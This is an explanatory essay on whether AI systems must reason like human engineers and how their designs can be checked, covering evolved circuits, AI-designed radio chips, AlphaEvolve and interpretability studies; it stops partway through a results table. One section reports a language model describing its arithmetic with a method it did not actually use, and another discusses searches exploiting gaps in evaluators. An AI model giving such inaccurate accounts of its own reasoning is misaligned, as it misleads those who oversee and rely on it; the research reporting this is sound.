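# Must AI think like a human to do good engineering, and how can its work be checked?

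## What does it mean for an AI to think like a human?

*Researchers leverage AI for wireless chip design* (Sullivan, 2025) describes an AI system that researchers at Princeton University and the Indian Institute of Technology built to lay out parts of wireless chips, which handle radio signals. The layouts look random but often outperform the best standard designs. Kaushik Sengupta, who led the work, said, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better."

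AI systems and automated search programs now produce circuits, algorithms, instruments and code by methods that no human engineer would use. This raises two separate questions. Must an AI reason as a human engineer does to produce good work? And must it reason that way for people to know that the work is good? Answering no to the first question does not settle the second. Sengupta's chips may outperform the standard ones, but someone still has to decide whether to put one in a car. He warns that the system also produces faulty arrangements, which human designers have to correct. Neither question depends on whether an AI is conscious.

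### Three kinds of resemblance

"Thinking like a human" can mean giving the same answers as a trained person. It can also mean using the same method, so that the system takes the steps a person would. Or it can mean using the same internal concepts, meaning that to reach its answer the system uses quantities that correspond to the ones an engineer has in mind, such as load or stress.

From here on, human-like reasoning means reaching an answer by concepts and steps that a trained person would use or recognise. Reaching similar answers is not enough. A spreadsheet agrees with an accountant on every sum, but the computer converts the figures to binary, adds them and converts the total back. An old mechanical cash register has much more in common with a child who adds two columns from right to left and carries the tens, because it may follow the same procedure.

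### Marr's three levels, applied to a beam

The cash register example comes from David Marr (1982), a neuroscientist who studied vision and wanted to separate several things people mean by "understanding" a machine or a brain. He distinguished three levels. The top level, computational theory, covers what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The middle level, representation and algorithm, covers how the system encodes its input and output and the procedure it uses to turn one into the other. The bottom level is the hardware that carries out the procedure. The levels constrain one another only loosely, so a designer has a wide choice at each.

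For example, an engineer might need to find the shallowest wooden joist that can span 4 metres and carry 2 kilonewtons (roughly the weight of 200 kilograms) on every metre of its length. The joist is 50 millimetres wide, and the timber yard sells depths in steps of 25 millimetres. The stress in the wood must stay below 10 newtons per square millimetre, and the middle may sag by no more than one three-hundredth of the span, which is 13.3 millimetres. The top level is the mapping from span, load and timber to a depth, together with the reason for it, which is that the floor should neither break nor sag too much.

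At the second level there are many ways to get the depth. An engineer would start with the bending moment, the turning effect of the load, which at mid-span is M = wL²/8, or 4 kilonewton-metres. The stress in a rectangular section of width b and depth d is 6M/(bd²), so strength alone requires a depth of at least 219 millimetres, and the next available size is 225. She would then check the sag, which is 5wL⁴/(384EI). Here I = bd³/12, and E is the stiffness of the wood, 10,000 newtons per square millimetre. A 225-millimetre joist sags by 14.0 millimetres, which is too much, but a 250-millimetre joist sags by 10.2, so she orders that size.

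In a second procedure, a program cuts a virtual joist into thousands of small blocks, calculates how each block pushes on its neighbours, and tries one depth after another until a joist passes. It uses none of these beam formulas. A third procedure uses a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted during training. After training on a large table of solved beams, it gives a depth in a single pass. If all goes well, both procedures also return 250 millimetres.

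The hardware also differs. The engineer uses her brain and a pencil, the simulation runs on a laptop, and the network may run on graphics processors. But the laptop could also run the engineer's formulas, and it would then use her method without sharing her biology.

The three kinds of resemblance fit this scheme. Giving the same answers is agreement at the top level, at least for the cases someone has tried. Method and concepts both belong to the second level, which Marr divides into the algorithm and the representation it works on. The representation matters because it makes some information easy to get at and other information harder. For example, it is easy to see that thirty-seven is not a power of ten when it is written as 37, and that it is not a power of two when it is written in binary as 100101. Similarly, the beam network might contain a quantity that tracks the bending moment,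 but combine it with others in a way that no textbook does. It might also contain no such quantity and still give the same answer, 250.

Marr wrote that different algorithms "tend to fail in radically different ways" when pushed to their limits or deprived of information. A network trained only on spans of up to 6 metres may return nonsense at 12 metres, where the engineer's formulas still hold. But her formulas assume an evenly spread load, so they will give wrong answers for a joist with a cast-iron stove at its middle. Failures can also reveal which method a system uses. Marr and Tomaso Poggio devised two algorithms that computed the same thing, depth from the slightly different images in the two eyes. Experiments on human perception persuaded them that the brain uses something close to the second algorithm, not the first.

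### The philosophical background

Philosophers use the term multiple realizability for the idea that one function can have many physical forms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* describes the version debated in philosophy of mind, that many distinct physical kinds can realise a single mental kind, such as pain. It also reports an everyday example from Ned Block and Jerry Fodor, in which a device is a mousetrap because it catches mice, whether it uses a spring or a pot of glue.

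Hilary Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, used the idea to argue against the theory that every mental state is a physical and chemical state of the brain. If that theory were true, a hungry octopus and a hungry mammal would have to be in the same brain state. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that at least one psychological state, perhaps hunger, has a different physical basis in the two animals. He accepted that the same structure sometimes evolves twice, as the eye did in octopuses and mammals, but he thought it ambitious to expect this for every mental state everywhere.

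In that argument, Putnam says that similar behaviour is a reason to suspect a similar functional organisation, meaning the pattern by which internal states lead to one another and to action. It is a much weaker reason to suspect similar physical details. So when an AI's answers match an engineer's, that is some evidence that its method matches too. This evidence may be weak, since three quite different procedures give the same answer for the joist. Agreement on unusual cases, including shared mistakes, would be stronger evidence. Putnam later argued, in 1988, that the same mental state can occur even in systems whose computational states differ, which weakens the link further.

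Critics think philosophers have overstated multiple realizability, the idea that different physical systems can have the same mental state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out an objection from Jaegwon Kim and John Bickle: neuroscientists learn about human vision by studying macaques, and they could learn little this way if each species saw by unrelated means. Nick Zangwill objects that animals with different senses and bodies share patterns of cause and effect only at the most general level of description. Neither objection changes the fact that mousetraps of different designs can all catch mice, and engineering needs only this kind of multiple realizability. But Zangwill's point still applies to engineering, because whether two systems do "the same thing" depends on how finely one describes it. Two programs for sizing beams may agree on every ordinary joist but differ on an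 impossible one, where the first reports an error and the second prints a depth.

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, reached a related view by thinking about design. In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), he described an artefact as a meeting point between an inner environment, its parts and their arrangement, and an outer environment, the surroundings in which it works. Its purpose and surroundings explain much of its form. A sundial and a ship's chronometer both tell the time, but they differ largely because one works in a sunny garden and the other on a rolling deck. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) read Marr's top level similarly, arguing that to explain why a system needs to compute something, one has to look outside the mechanism, at its environment and tasks. In John Anderson's rational analysis, a similar research programme described in the Open Encyclopedia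 of Cognitive Science, researchers start from a system's goals and the structure of its environment and ask what form of thinking would suit them.

If this is right, a person and an AI that face the same task should come to share some features because the task requires them. Resemblance would then result from good work rather than be required for it. The more a task limits the possible solutions, the more resemblance we should expect. The joist leaves almost no choice. An advanced wireless chip, according to Sengupta in Sullivan, has more possible configurations than there are atoms in the universe, and there is no obvious reason why a search through them should lead to the same designs that humans reached.

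### Aeroplanes and birds

People often argue that machines need not copy humans by pointing out that aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. *When Planes Fly Better than Birds*, by the computer scientist Soumya Banerjee (2025), develops this argument. Engineers took some inspiration from birds, but they used aerodynamic principles to build fixed-wing machines that outperform them. Banerjee argues that AI systems likewise exploit statistical and combinatorial properties of data without reproducing the brain. His examples include AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Human thought is shaped by slow neurons and limited memory, so a designer who imitates it may import those limits unnecessarily. Banerjee also assumes that language models reason in non-human ways, a claim that needs evidence.

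He still recommends human-like reasoning where people have to understand and trust a system, as in medicine or the courts. He also concedes that the comparison with flight may mislead, because flight obeys physical laws that people understand well, whereas intelligence is closely tied to goals, values and context.

The comparison between aeroplanes and birds is good support for the view that an AI need not think like a human to do good engineering. It helps much less with how to check the AI's work, because the people who first trusted aeroplanes had measurements and could inspect the parts. The theory of lift was still incomplete when the Wright brothers flew in 1903, but they had measured the lift of model wings in their own wind tunnel, and anyone could look at the finished machine's spars and wires. As the theory matured, it covered the wings of both birds and aeroplanes, so people could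 judge the unfamiliar wing by the same science that explained the familiar one. Marr likewise argued that nobody can understand flight by studying feathers alone, but that feathers make sense once one knows aerodynamics. No comparable theory yet covers the inner workings of a large neural network, and its parts are not labelled with what they do.

The radio chip is somewhere between the two. Perhaps nobody can explain why a given random-looking shape works, but engineers can simulate it or test it on a bench because it is a piece of metal that obeys the known laws of electromagnetism. They can't check the AI that proposed it in the same way.

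### Terms for judging a design

The design process is how someone or something finds a solution, and the design is the solution itself. People may understand either one without the other. Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025) explains that human designers build up from circuits they know, while Sengupta's group starts from the requirements and works backwards. Anyone can follow that idea, but the resulting layouts still defy intuition. The neural network that sizes joists is the opposite case, because its route to the answer is obscure but the answer is a plank, which is easy to understand.

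A specification states in writing what a design must do and under which conditions. An evaluator is the program, simulation or measurement that scores a candidate design. The two should agree, but an automated search uses only the score. If the evaluator for the joist calculates stress but not sag, it will pass the 225-millimetre joist, which is strong enough but exceeds the specified sag limit by less than a millimetre, and the search will deliver that joist every time.

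Verification means checking that a design meets its specification, while validation means checking that the specification captures what people want. A floor whose joists meet the limits for stress and sag may still shake when someone walks across it, and verification won't reveal this if the specification doesn't cover vibration.

Careful thinkers can miss gaps of this kind. Marr explained why a cash register adds by listing four rules that shoppers would accept: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't change the total, paying for them in separate piles doesn't change it either, and returning an item cancels its price. He held that these rules define addition, but the algebraic laws he names also fit other operations. A till that starts again from zero whenever it reaches 100 obeys all four, yet it charges 20 for two items priced at 60 each. (The rule about piles excludes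 this till only if the shopper adds up the separate bills correctly, which already assumes addition.) A shop could check such a till against Marr's list and miss the error.

The last term is opacity. A result is opaque when people cannot read through all the steps that led to it, or cannot understand them. When a program tries ten billion layouts and keeps the best, each step is easy to understand, but there are too many for anyone to read. A small neural network may take few enough steps for a person to write down every multiplication and still not know what the numbers represent. Opacity also depends on who is examining the steps and how much time they have.

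Marr complained of something close to this in the AI programs of his day. Their makers often had no theory of the task, so they frequently could not tell whether a program would handle a particular case without running it. The network's opacity hardly matters for the joist, because the theory of bending exists and an engineer can check the proposed depth with a few lines of arithmetic. Where nobody has such a theory, people can only run the system and watch what it does, and philosophers disagree about how much more they need before they are justified in relying on it.

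## Has reasoning unlike ours produced good engineering?

### A circuit that evolved on a real chip

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Adrian Thompson, 1996) describes a circuit that a program found by trial and error on a real chip, without using any theory of electronics. Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used a corner of 10 by 10 cells on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip of many small logic cells that software can rewire by writing new values into its memory. A string of 1,800 bits set what each of the 100 cells did and how it connected to its neighbours.

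The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz square wave from a 10-kilohertz one, holding its output at one voltage for the first and another for the second. Thompson didn't allow a clock or outside components that set a time scale, either of which would have made the task easy. Each cell reacts within a few billionths of a second, so the cells had to distinguish periods around 100,000 times longer than their delays. Many people thought this would be impossible.

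His program was a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates natural selection. It began with 50 random strings. It loaded each one into the chip, played ten half-second bursts of tone in random order, and scored the string by the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The program made the other 49 from high-ranking parents, often splicing two together and altering a few bits in each. It ran about 250,000 tests over 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks. The number of possible strings has more than 500 digits, so the program tried only a tiny fraction of them.

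The best circuit in the first generation held its output at 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220, the best one copied its input to its output. By generation 2,550, it produced waveforms that Thompson said "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". Engineers keep logic cells fully on or fully off, but the cells are amplifiers and can also operate in between, and nothing in the score ruled that out. By about generation 4,100, the last stray spikes had disappeared, and the output switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts.

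Thompson tested which cells mattered by holding them at constant values. He could freeze all but 32 without hurting the circuit's performance. Some of those 32 had no wired path to the output, yet freezing one of them made performance much worse. He suspected that they affected their neighbours through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

The circuit worked perfectly over the range of about 10°C that the population had experienced during evolution, but its output flickered on one tone when Thompson made the chip hotter or colder than that. He also loaded the final population into a different region of the same chip. The previously fittest circuit lost about 7% of its score there, but another circuit came within 0.1% of perfect, and 100 more generations restored full performance. Thompson proposed evolving future circuits on about ten chips at once, from separate batches and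 at different temperatures and voltages, so that only designs that worked on all of them would score well.

In *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics*, Thompson and Paul Layzell later asked whether people need to understand bizarre circuits that work. They found that the circuit responds to the length of a single pulse. While the input is high, no part they could observe changes. Yet the output takes the right value within 200 billionths of a second after the pulse ends, so something on the chip must have stored the pulse's length. They guessed that a small unintended capacitance slowly gains or loses charge, but they could not confirm it. The circuit did not work in simulation or when they rebuilt it from separate chips.

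Thompson and Layzell did explain most of the rest. After each pulse, one part of the circuit starts to oscillate, and how the oscillation begins depends on the pulse's length. Two other parts turn that difference into a steady output. The unwired cells lie along the paths of these signals and adjust their timing. Thompson and Layzell also established that every high half of the input wave resets the whole circuit to the same logical state, so it is very unlikely to drift slowly into misbehaviour. They established this without knowing how the timing works, and a five-second test could not have shown it.

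The circuit is weak as a product. It met its specification in one place on one chip, in a mild climate. Thompson thought it used much less silicon than a human design would, but he did not build one to compare, and he admitted that a brilliant designer might prove him wrong. The circuit is still unusually clear evidence about method. Its score was a physical measurement, so its success can't be due to a faulty simulator, and the search never used a concept such as frequency or delay.

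### Radio chips that look like QR codes

Thompson could test a new circuit in five seconds because he only had to rewrite a memory. A radio engineer testing a new shape of metal has to simulate it or have it made. The group at Princeton and the Indian Institute of Technology, whose random-looking layouts Sullivan described, replaces the slow physical simulation with a surrogate model, a fast learned approximation. According to *Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways*, Emir Ali Karahan, Zheng Liu, Aggraj Gupta and colleagues combined deep learning with an evolutionary algorithm to generate antennas, filters and power splitters. The neural network predicts how a layout will affect a radio signal, and the evolutionary algorithm uses those predictions to choose which layouts to keep and vary.

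Zhou, Chang and Widén (2026), a team in Finland and Sweden, published detailed numbers for a project of the same kind in *Deep Learning-Driven Black-Box Doherty Power Amplifier With Pixelated Output Combiner*. They designed a Doherty amplifier, a type in wide commercial use. It has a main amplifier, an auxiliary amplifier that turns on when the signal is strong, and a piece of metal called a combiner that merges their outputs. The combiner is hard to design because it must also change the electrical load on each amplifier as the power rises.

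The team used ordinary theory to calculate the impedances that the combiner should have, based on measurements of the transistors under different loads. Z₁₁ and Z₂₂ relate each amplifier's voltage to its own current, and Z₁₂ relates it to the other amplifier's current. A piece of metal that wastes no power can provide these values only if Re(Z₁₂)² = Re(Z₁₁) × Re(Z₂₂), where Re means the resistive part, so the team chose the timing between the two amplifiers to satisfy that equation. An engineer would normally then pick a standard arrangement of metal lines and tune its dimensions. The team instead divided a square about 27 millimetres wide into 15 by 15 tiles, each either metal or empty, which allows 2²²⁵ layouts, or about 5 × 10⁶⁷.

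They simulated 77,000 random layouts, which took about 129 hours on a desktop processor. They turned each layout into eight training examples through rotations, reflections and similar changes. The network learned to predict, from the tile pattern alone, how much of a signal entering at one connection comes out at the others. A genetic algorithm could then compare many layouts with the target without simulating each one.

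The team built two of the resulting amplifiers and measured them. At 2.75 gigahertz, both delivered more than 25 watts, and at best they turned over 74% of the supplied power into radio output. Their efficiency was still above 52% at about an eighth of full power, roughly the average level of the 5G-style signal used in the tests. These measurements are better evidence than any accuracy figure for the network. The network was trained on almost none of the possible layouts, and a genetic algorithm might well have chosen one for which the network's predictions were wrong. The finished amplifiers would then have missed their targets when measured.

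Other groups have also measured finished hardware. *Deep learning based inverse designed millimeter wave passives* (Karahan, Liu and Sengupta, 2023) reported a power amplifier that handles several gigabits per second. USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026) describes algorithms that produce smaller and better chips and use several of a chip's metal layers, whereas the earlier Princeton work used one. The method also works for light. Live Science's *'Beyond human intuition'* covers three optical chip components up to 500 times smaller than usual, including mirrors 11 thousandths of a millimetre long that reflect up to 98.5% of the light. Toby Bi, who worked on them, said the structure the optimisation finds is "often one no human would have drawn".

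Engineers have trouble repairing a layout when they can't see how it works. Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* quotes a 2026 article in *IEEE Spectrum* in which Kaushik Sengupta says that one amplifier "looked more like an arbitrary pattern or perhaps a QR code". According to Electronics For You's *AI Finds RF Chip Designs That Humans Miss*, the Princeton group now offers engineers two modes. One aims for the highest performance with highly unconventional layouts, and the other gives layouts closer to traditional ones, which are easier to analyse, debug and check.

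In a more recent experiment, *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?*, Zhou and Sengupta (2026) kept the strange layouts and looked for an explanation afterwards. (Jonathan Zhou of Princeton is not the Zhou of the Doherty amplifiers.) They gave the layouts to the language model Claude Opus 5.5 as rows of text characters and asked it to redescribe each one as a conventional circuit of inductors, capacitors and transmission lines. The model had no calculator, code or simulator. It read the connections correctly in all 22 layouts, but it placed features about 16% too low in frequency. It came within 15% of the intended frequency for only three of the eight designs that a genetic algorithm had produced.

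Zhou and Sengupta then gave the model seven layouts that failed their specifications. It could change at most twelve tiles and see the results of five simulations. All seven layouts improved, and five met their specifications. In one, the model identified a large patch of metal as a capacitor plate connected only to ground, and proposed changing two tiles to join it to the signal path. It predicted the loss would fall from 0.80 to 0.42 decibels, and the simulation gave 0.46.

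Human concepts probably describe that patch of metal fairly well, because an explanation invented after the fact would rarely predict the effect of a change so closely. This is so even though the search that placed the metal there used none of those concepts. But the evidence is thin, because each repair ran only once and was checked only in simulation. Zhou and Sengupta also did not compare the model with a simple search given the same five simulations, so it is unclear how much the model's reading of the circuit contributed to the repairs.

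### Gravitational-wave detectors that exist only in simulation

In *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2025), Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari applied automated search to much larger instruments. Gravitational waves are tiny stretchings of space that reach Earth from events such as colliding black holes. The LIGO detectors in the United States look for them by sending laser light down two 4-kilometre arms and comparing the light that returns.

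The program, Urania, starts with a general arrangement with room for many lasers, mirrors and beam splitters. It gives the components random settings, such as how much light each mirror reflects, and simulates the instrument's sensitivity. It then repeatedly adjusts the settings in whichever direction improves the sensitivity. Because this can end at a mediocre design that no small change improves, the program runs many searches from different starting points. Afterwards it simplifies the instrument by removing components that contribute little.

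The researchers published more than 50 designs that outperform, in simulation, the best design human experts had proposed under comparable constraints. The largest gain was a 50-fold increase in the volume of the universe a detector could observe, which means it could observe about 3.7 times as far, because volume grows with the cube of distance.

Physicists later explained some of the designs. In *Quanta Magazine* in 2025, Anil Ananthaswamy described one that baffled Adhikari's team because it sent the light around an additional 3-kilometre ring before it reached the sensor. After months of work, they concluded that the ring reduced quantum noise through a principle that Russian theorists had identified decades earlier but nobody had tried in practice. The program had no explicit statement of that theory, but it reached the same arrangement because the arrangement performed well under the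 laws of optics built into the simulator.

Nobody has built any of these detectors, so the case is evidence that search can find promising designs that people can partly explain, but not yet evidence of good engineering, as the amplifiers are. A simulator may model the optics perfectly but omit whatever makes it hard to hold dozens of mirrors steady over several kilometres. The explanations help because a team that knows why a ring reduces noise can judge which imperfections would spoil the effect, and could test the principle on a table-top before anyone builds a tunnel.

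### AlphaEvolve and readable results

The searches so far returned bits, metal tiles or mirror settings. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, returns computer code. Alexander Novikov and colleagues (2025) describe it in *AlphaEvolve: A coding agent for scientific and algorithmic discovery*. A user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that runs any version of the program and gives it one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats a loop:

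1. It picks earlier versions of the program from a database and puts them, with their scores, into a prompt.
2. A language model reads the prompt and proposes a change to the code.
3. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it.
4. Promising versions go into the database, which keeps a varied collection so that the search doesn't settle too early on one idea.

Genetic algorithms like Thompson's change bits at random. AlphaEvolve's changes come from a model trained on a great deal of human code, so many are ones a programmer might try. The overall process is still unlike a human's, because no programmer writes thousands of versions of a function and chooses between them by score alone.

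In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner used AlphaEvolve in two modes. In search mode, AlphaEvolve evolves a program that has a fixed amount of time to search for one good object, such as an arrangement of points in a square, and is scored on the best object it finds. The mathematicians want the object and can discard the code. In generaliser mode, the program has to construct a good object for any size of problem, and is scored on several sizes. A program that does well on all of them may contain a general rule, which people can read and try to prove. Search mode may produce an excellent object through a tangle of special tricks, so writing the code in a readable programming language does not guarantee that people can understand the method.

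Google's data centres supplied an engineering problem. Novikov and colleagues wanted a better rule for assigning incoming jobs to machines. A machine that runs out of memory while half its processors sit idle has stranded those processors, because no further job will fit. AlphaEvolve found a rule that gives each machine the score

−(c + m + c/m + m/c),

where c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. The job goes to the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job needs 4 processor cores and 16 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 8 cores and 32 gigabytes free scores −3, because both shares are one half. A machine with 8 cores and 128 gigabytes free scores about −4.9, because the job would take half of its cores but only an eighth of its memory, so the ratio c/m is 4. The rule prefers the first machine, on which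 the job would use up both resources at the same rate.

The team scored candidate rules in a simulator that replayed past workloads, tested the winner on recent workloads the search had not used, and then deployed it. Measurements across Google's data centres agreed with the simulator's results. On average the rule recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources, and Google had been using it for over a year when the paper appeared. The team preferred it to a neural network trained for the same job, partly because engineers could read the rule, predict its behaviour and debug it. They can do this without knowing why the rule beats the alternatives.

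AlphaEvolve also edited a circuit for Google's TPUs, the company's own AI chips. The circuit does arithmetic for multiplying matrices, and engineers had already optimised it heavily. AlphaEvolve proposed a small change to the circuit's source code that removed unnecessary bits, and the chip's designers confirmed that the circuit still computed the right results. The gain was modest, since the standard tools that turn such code into a physical circuit would have made the same saving later. But because the change was written in the language chip designers already use, they could check it as they would check a colleague's.

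Later projects work in a similar way. Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas* describes ArchAgent, a system from the University of California, Berkeley, that builds on AlphaEvolve. It writes rules for deciding which data a processor should drop from its small, fast memory. In two days it found a rule that made the processor 5.3% faster than the previous best rule did on a set of Google workloads. On an older test that researchers had already optimized for heavily, it took 18 days to gain 0.9%.

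OpenAI reports in *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* that changes proposed by its models reduced the area of logic cells by about 13% in one unit of its Jalapeño chip and 10% in another. One redesigned multiplier took about 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. OpenAI says the changes worked in the manufactured chip. The area figures are the company's own estimates, and the models were improving a chip whose overall design came from engineers.

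### Is search a kind of thinking?

A sceptic may accept all these results but deny that they involve reasoning. Thompson's program changed bits at random and kept whatever scored well. It had no model of what a tone was, so "reasoning unlike ours" is a generous description of what it did.

The objection seems right about genetic algorithms, but it supports the case that good engineering doesn't require human-like reasoning. If a process with no concepts can produce a working amplifier, human concepts can't be necessary for producing one. The objection is stronger against a different claim, that a system that reasons with alien concepts deserves trust as a reasoner. Nobody had to trust Thompson's program, because people could test whether the chip told the tones apart.

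The objection also depends on too sharp a distinction between searching and thinking. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell described human problem solving as a search through possibilities, guided by rules of thumb. The Wright brothers' wind-tunnel tests were such a search too. An engineer differs from other searchers in how few candidates she needs, because she can use theory to decide where to look. AlphaEvolve is somewhere in between, since its language model makes informed guesses and its evaluator discards most of them. When Novikov and colleagues switched off parts of the system in turn, results got worse without the evolutionary loop and also with only a smaller language model, so the good designs came from guessing and selection together.

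The sceptic's better argument is that people supplied the evaluator, which took a good deal of ordinary engineering thought. Thompson's early attempts failed because he scored only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1, which gave partial successes no credit. He then had to adjust the score so that a plain wire from input to output earned nothing, because the search otherwise got stuck on such useless circuits. Zhou and colleagues needed amplifier theory to know which impedances to ask for. According to Electronics For You, engineers in the Princeton work still define the circuit's architecture and leave only the physical layout to the AI. Sagar Karandikar, one of ArchAgent's makers, told Tom's Hardware that "there is still a lot of human guidance", with people supplying the high-level ideas and the language model working out the details.

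So in every case, people reasoned about what they wanted and how to recognise it. The cases show that a design can be produced from a specification without human-like reasoning, but not that a whole engineering project can be completed without it. People also have to close any loopholes in the evaluator themselves.

They are also cases that someone chose to publish. The seven faulty layouts that Zhou and Sengupta repaired came from an earlier study of designs in which the genetic algorithm had missed its target. A handful of successes is enough to refute the claim that good engineering requires human-like reasoning, but not to estimate how often an unfamiliar method will succeed on new problems. This matters less where a good evaluator exists, because the failures show up in the scores and waste only computing time.

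Much engineering has no such evaluator. No simulator can test whether a software design will still make sense to the programmers who maintain it in ten years, or whether a hospital has asked for the right ventilation system. On such questions, engineers give reasons and their colleagues judge them. Language models now give reasons too, in prose that reads much like an engineer's. How closely that prose reflects the way they reach their answers has to be tested by experiment.

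## How human-like is the reasoning of today's models?

Training mostly rewards a language model for producing the right words, however it arrives at them. Because the model learns from text that people wrote, including textbooks, worked solutions and arguments between engineers, we might expect it to reason more like us than Thompson's genetic algorithm did. But a model trained on many descriptions of long addition can learn to describe the method and may still add in some other way. Researchers have to examine the model's internal calculations to find out which method it uses. They have done this most completely for a small network that wasn't trained on text.

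### A network that adds by turning a dial

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, to do modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the days of the week. If the days are numbered 0 to 6, five days after day 4 is day 2, because 5 + 4 = 9 and 9 − 7 = 2. The network worked with 113 numbers instead of seven. Its training data contained the answers to 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and at first it memorised those but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it also got nearly all the unseen pairs right, so it must have learned a general method.

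The researchers worked out the method from the network's internal numbers. The network places each number on a circle, like an hour on a clock face. In the seven-day version, each step is a seventh of a turn, or 51.4 degrees. The network represents each position by the cosine and sine of its angle, which say how far across and how far up the point lies. To add two numbers it has to add two angles, and it does so with identities that students learn in trigonometry:

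cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 5 + 4, the angles are 257.1 and 205.7 degrees. Their cosines are −0.22 and −0.90, and their sines are −0.97 and −0.43. The first identity gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22, and the second gives 0.97. Those are the coordinates of the point two steps round the circle, which is day 2. There is no need to subtract seven, because a full turn leads back to the start.

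The network then has to convert the point into an answer. It gives every candidate c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is the angle of one step. The right answer scores 1, but on a single circle its neighbours score nearly as well. With 113 numbers, the number next to the right answer would score 0.998. So the network does the same calculation on several circles with different step sizes and adds up the scores. Two circles are enough to show the effect for 5 + 4:

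| Candidate day | Circle with steps of 1/7 turn | Circle with steps of 2/7 turn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

Only the right answer gets the top score on both circles. The trained network mainly used five circles, with steps of 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a full turn. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the numbers on either side of it each score about −2.

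Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by deleting parts of the calculation. Without those five step sizes, the network did no better than chance. When they deleted the other 95% of the possible step sizes instead, it did slightly better than it had with nothing deleted.

It is hard to say whether this counts as human-like reasoning. A trained person can recognise every step, though it took researchers a good deal of work to do so. A clock face uses the same idea of numbers on a circle, but nobody works out a date by multiplying cosines. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also cites earlier work in which changing the training settings led networks to learn quite different methods for the same addition.

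### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how their language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, and found two paths running in parallel. One path estimates the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92. The other finds the last digit exactly, because a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model then combines the two results to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

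When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is the method taught in school, but when the researchers traced this conversation, they found the same two paths as before. The model had learned to explain sums from people's explanations, and had separately learned to do them through whatever internal changes made its answers right.

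Some of the method is familiar, though, because the model has memorised the sums of single digits, as children do. It also uses these sums well beyond arithmetic exercises. The component for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" became active while the model was processing a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. A volume's year is its number plus 1959, so the model needed that component to predict 1995. When the researchers swapped it for the component that adds two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. A pupil who had only memorised the schoolbook procedure might not notice that predicting the year requires addition.

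People also misdescribe how they think. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache compare the model's false account of its addition with the fictitious explanations that people sometimes give of their own choices. Someone adding 36 and 59 in her head may add 60 to 36 and take away 1, then write down the carrying method because that's how she was taught to show her working. So a wrong explanation doesn't prove that a system thinks unlike a human, but a model's description of a familiar method is weak evidence that it used that method. Models that write a long chain of thought (the text a model produces while working towards an answer) may give more faithful explanations, meaning ones that report what actually caused the answer, but that needs separate evidence.

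### Correct answers from unintended rules

ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles, can reveal differences in method that an arithmetic problem would not. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The designers built the puzzles around 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". According to *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023), people solved 91% of them and the language model GPT-4 solved 25%.

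Two years later, the gap in scores had mostly closed. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested three newer models and asked each for its rule in words as well as its finished grid. They then judged whether each rule captured the idea the puzzle's designers intended. The models received the grids as tables of numbers and could run Python code, while the human results came from an earlier experiment that used pictures. All the scores count first attempts only.

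| Solver | Correct grids | Share of correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 76% | about 27% |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | about 27% |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | about 19% |
| Humans | 73% | about 7% |

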